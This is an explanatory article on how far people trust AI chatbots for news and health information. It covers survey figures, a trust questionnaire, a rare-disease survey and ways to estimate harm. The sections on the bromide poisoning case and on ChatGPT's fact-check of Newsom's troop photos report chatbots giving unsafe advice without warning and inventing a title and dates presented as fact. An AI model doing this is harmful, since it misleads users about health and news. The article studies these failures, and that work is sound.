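The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who use chatbots for news and 17% among everyone else. Only about one person in ten uses chatbots for news, so the 20% mostly reflects the views of people who don't.

Pew found a similar gap on health. Of those who get health information from chatbots, 18% called it highly accurate and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Of those who get it from doctors and other providers, 65% called it highly accurate. But 45% of frequent chatbot users rated chatbots' health information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used chatbots sometimes or rarely.

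Good experiences may have raised frequent users' trust. Equally, people who already trusted chatbots may use them more, and people who caught a bad error may have stopped using them. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and 40 of them think it is highly accurate. If half of the other 60 stop using it, 70 users remain, and the share who think it highly accurate rises from 40% to 57%, even though nobody changed their mind and the chatbot didn't improve.

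People can also value a chatbot for reasons other than accuracy. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of health users found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. Speed was the most common reason for asking. Other reasons included low cost and not wanting to discuss a problem with a person. Someone who wants a list of questions to take to a doctor can benefit from an answer that contains a mistake. Accuracy matters more for the 15% of adults who use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor.

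### How researchers build a trust questionnaire

When a survey asks a single question about trust, each person decides what the word means. Kopka and colleagues developed the TAIGHA scale to measure trust in one piece of AI health advice more carefully. They defined trust as willingness to follow the advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as avoiding it because one expects it to harm. Each has a cognitive part, what a person expects to happen, and an emotional part, such as feeling reassured or tense.

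GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate statements from these definitions. Software removed statements that were too similar or didn't group reliably with the others, which left 28. Ten experts then rated the relevance of each, and the researchers kept the ten statements that at least nine experts had judged relevant. Thirty members of the public confirmed that these were clear. Five measure trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five measure distrust. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

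The main test used the 385 people in the UK who chose where to seek care before and after reading a model's advice. Kopka and colleagues checked several things:

- Answers to statements about the same attitude should agree with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust.
- Scores should resemble those from established questionnaires on related attitudes. The correlation between the trust score and a widely used survey of trust in automated systems was 0.67.
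- Scores should have little to do with unrelated matters. The correlation between trust and how much effort the task took was zero.
- Scores should help predict whether people follow the advice. Here the correlation was 0.35 for trust and −0.19 for distrust.

The last two correlations are modest. If half of the people trusted the advice and half followed it, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about 68% of those who trusted it followed it, compared with about 32% of those who didn't trust it. On similar assumptions, a correlation of −0.19 would mean that about 40% of people who distrusted the advice still followed it.

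Even these figures may overstate the link between questionnaire scores and following the advice, because participants filled in the questionnaire after making their final choice. Someone who had just followed the advice may have rated it more highly to be consistent. Scores on the older survey of trust in automated systems had a correlation of 0.24 with following the advice. Only 146 people took this part of the test, so TAIGHA's higher correlation could be due to chance.

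A statistical model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the survey responses better than one with a single score. A person can expect advice to help and still feel uneasy about taking it. Adding sources to an answer might therefore ease a reader's worries without increasing their confidence that the answer is right. Neither score measures whether the advice deserved trust.

### Doubting a chatbot and using it anyway

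*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 people, about a third of them patients and the rest parents or guardians of a child with a rare disease. Only 6.1% rated AI health information more trustworthy than traditional sources, while 28.7% rated it equally trustworthy, 39.1% rated it less trustworthy and 26.1% weren't sure. Yet 37 people reported that AI had influenced their medical decisions.

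Those percentages are shares of all 115 respondents, including 52 who had never used AI for a rare disease. If the 37 people whose decisions AI influenced were all among the 63 who had, they make up 59% of users. The 78.3% who had not discussed AI information with a clinician are also a share of all respondents. They number 90, and up to 52 of them had never used AI for a rare disease, so at least 38 of the 63 users, or 60%, had not raised the subject. Of the 23 people who did raise it, 14 found the clinician supportive and 9 found the clinician sceptical.

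These respondents had good reasons to try a source they doubted. They had consulted an average of 7.3 health professionals before getting the right diagnosis, and more than a third had waited at least three years for it. One patient gave ChatGPT all their past lab results and doctors' notes, and it named a disease that a specialist later confirmed.

Many respondents described checking what they read, but some did so by asking a second AI tool, which could make the same mistakes. One parent noticed that an AI tool had misread the type of mutation in a genetic report, an error that few people would recognise. The respondents came from patient networks and three-quarters had a degree, so other patients may be less careful.

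Hospital patients also seem to support AI under certain conditions. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients generally favoured the use of AI, but they preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead the decisions. The patients were not selected at random, and the survey was about AI in medicine generally. Their support may not extend to consulting a chatbot at home, where no physician leads the decision.

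People who get their news from AI describe a similar compromise. Columbia Journalism Review reports on interviews with 20 people, all of whom preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. A researcher said many of them find the convenience worth the loss of accuracy for most of what they do. ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026) describes a small study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, in which many people regarded chatbots as neutral and kept trusting them despite factual errors. Both studies are too small to show how common this attitude is.

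General worry about AI differs from distrust of its answers. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, but many were thinking about issues such as privacy, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of people who were more concerned than excited about AI still used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited.

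Readers' behaviour can also change when their trust scores do not. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how 40 readers responded to notices about the use of AI in writing news articles. A detailed notice lowered their trust scores and a one-line notice did not, but readers checked sources more often after either one. In interviews, they said they checked mainly because the topic interested them, and that trust was a secondary reason.

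### Why surveys can't show whether trust follows errors

To find out whether trust changes with the error rate, researchers need to measure both for the same people. Polls measure only trust, and respondents can't report the error rate because they don't know how often their chatbot has been wrong. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), half of Americans find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether the health information they come across is accurate.

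An audit's average error rate doesn't show how often a particular person encounters errors, because that depends on what they ask. "Highly accurate" also has no agreed meaning. One person might use it for a source that is right 90% of the time, while another might expect 99%.

Comparing countries suggests that something other than accuracy affects trust. Press Gazette reports that 6% of people in the UK trust answers from AI chatbots, compared with a fifth across all the countries surveyed. The leading chatbots are largely the same everywhere, and in the audit of voting questions they more often failed to answer in Spanish than in English. A higher error rate is therefore unlikely to explain British distrust. Only 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for news, so most of that distrust probably doesn't come from reading their answers.

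Surveys are also not very reliable on how often people check chatbots' answers. About 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through to the sources. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, participants opened a link in only 26% of the answers that included links. The tasks and people were different, but the Reuters Institute itself cautions that people may misremember what they do or give answers that make them look good.

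A better study would ask volunteers to share their chatbot conversations. Experts could score the answers without knowing how much each volunteer trusted the chatbot, and researchers could then compare each volunteer's trust with the error rate in their own conversations. Repeating this after several months would show whether volunteers who had encountered more errors came to trust the chatbot less or stopped using it.

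### What doctors know about the bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the original report on the man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He had studied nutrition at college and was surprised to find advice only on cutting sodium, so he experimented on himself by cutting out chloride. He bought the bromide online.

When the man arrived at hospital, he did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride, which was odd because he had stopped eating it. The common laboratory test can register bromide as chloride, and after talking to poison-control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromide poisoning was the most likely cause. Within a day of arriving, he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. He was very thirsty but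 suspicious of the water staff offered him. He improved with fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and was still stable without the drug two weeks after leaving.

The doctors confirmed the poisoning by measuring the bromide in the man's blood. The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker. They had no record of the conversation, only his recollection of it, which he gave while recovering from psychosis. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The answer may have included a warning that he ignored.

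The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test makes the man's account more plausible but can't confirm it, because a chatbot's answer depends on the exact question and on what came before it.

If the man's question was as general as the doctors', the answer may have been true of uses such as cleaning, and the fault would be the missing warning. In that case, an audit that counted only false statements would not have flagged the answer that led to the best-known injury.

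### A false fact-check on social media

ChatGPT falsely claimed that Gavin Newsom's photos of sleeping troops came from Kabul, but nobody knows how much harm the claim did. People on X were also accusing Newsom of using old photos, so some who believed the accusation may never have seen ChatGPT's answer.

Researchers could trace some of the answer's influence through the title and dates that ChatGPT made up. Many people might have guessed that the photos were old, but hardly anyone else would have invented the same details. People who repeated them in posts almost certainly got them from the chatbot, directly or through someone else. Counting those posts would give a minimum for how far the answer spread, but not for how many people believed it.

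### Who gets the blame

Press Gazette describes a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK, which found that distorted AI answers also damage trust in the publishers they draw on. Only 36% of adults thought AI providers were responsible for ensuring the answers were accurate.

Some of this blame is understandable, because a reader who sees a false statement attributed to the BBC can't tell without opening the article whether the BBC or the chatbot made the mistake, and few readers open it. Sometimes the outlet was wrong and the chatbot repeated its error accurately. A court can look more closely, and ScheerPost reports that a German court found that Google's AI summary tool had produced new statements of its own by misinterpreting information online.

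The BBC has an interest in the result, and people may react differently to a real error than they predict in a survey. An experiment could answer the question better by showing people the same false answer with or without a publisher's name, telling them it was false, and then measuring their trust in that publisher. It would also need to tell some participants that the chatbot introduced the error, to see whether this correction restores their trust.

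### How often harm happens

One well-documented case report can prove that a type of harm is possible, but it can't show how often the harm happens, because nobody has counted the other people who asked a similar question. Medical journals also favor unusual cases. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to interest them, but a patient who delays treatment for an ordinary infection because a chatbot reassured them probably wouldn't appear in a case report.

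Those less dramatic cases may be far more common. According to DHInsights, one in seven patients avoided a visit to a clinician after using AI. Presumably some didn't need the visit and others missed care they needed, but the poll doesn't show how many were in each group.

Asking people directly about harm has its own problems. In the rare-disease survey, seven people reported harm or a negative outcome from AI. If all seven were users, that is 11% of users. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 5% to 21%. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as harm and could report only harm they had noticed and connected to AI.

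A rough estimate could combine three figures. If *d* is the share of health answers that contain a dangerous error, *f* is the share of those that people follow, and *i* is the share of followed errors that cause an injury, the number of injuries per million answers is

1,000,000 × *dfi*.

With made-up values of 1%, 50% and 5%, this gives 250 injuries per million answers. But if each true value could be anywhere from a third to three times these figures, the result could range from about 9 to 4,500, with *f* capped at 100%. Audits by doctors could narrow down *d*, and experiments could help estimate *f*, but estimating *i* requires following real patients.

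Counting injuries would take a very large study. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each year, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. A smaller study could start with the injuries. Emergency departments and poison centres could ask patients with unexplained poisonings or dangerously late diagnoses whether they had consulted a chatbot, and ask similar patients without those problems the same question. If chatbot use were much more common in the first group, that would suggest harm, although sicker people may be more likely to consult one.

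Such a study depends on clinicians asking every patient about chatbot use, because many won't mention it unprompted. The man with bromide poisoning didn't at first, and most of the AI users in the rare-disease survey had never raised the subject with a clinician. The study would also need to count benefits, as when ChatGPT identified a patient's disease, and to consider what people would have done without a chatbot, since they might have found the same bad advice on a website.
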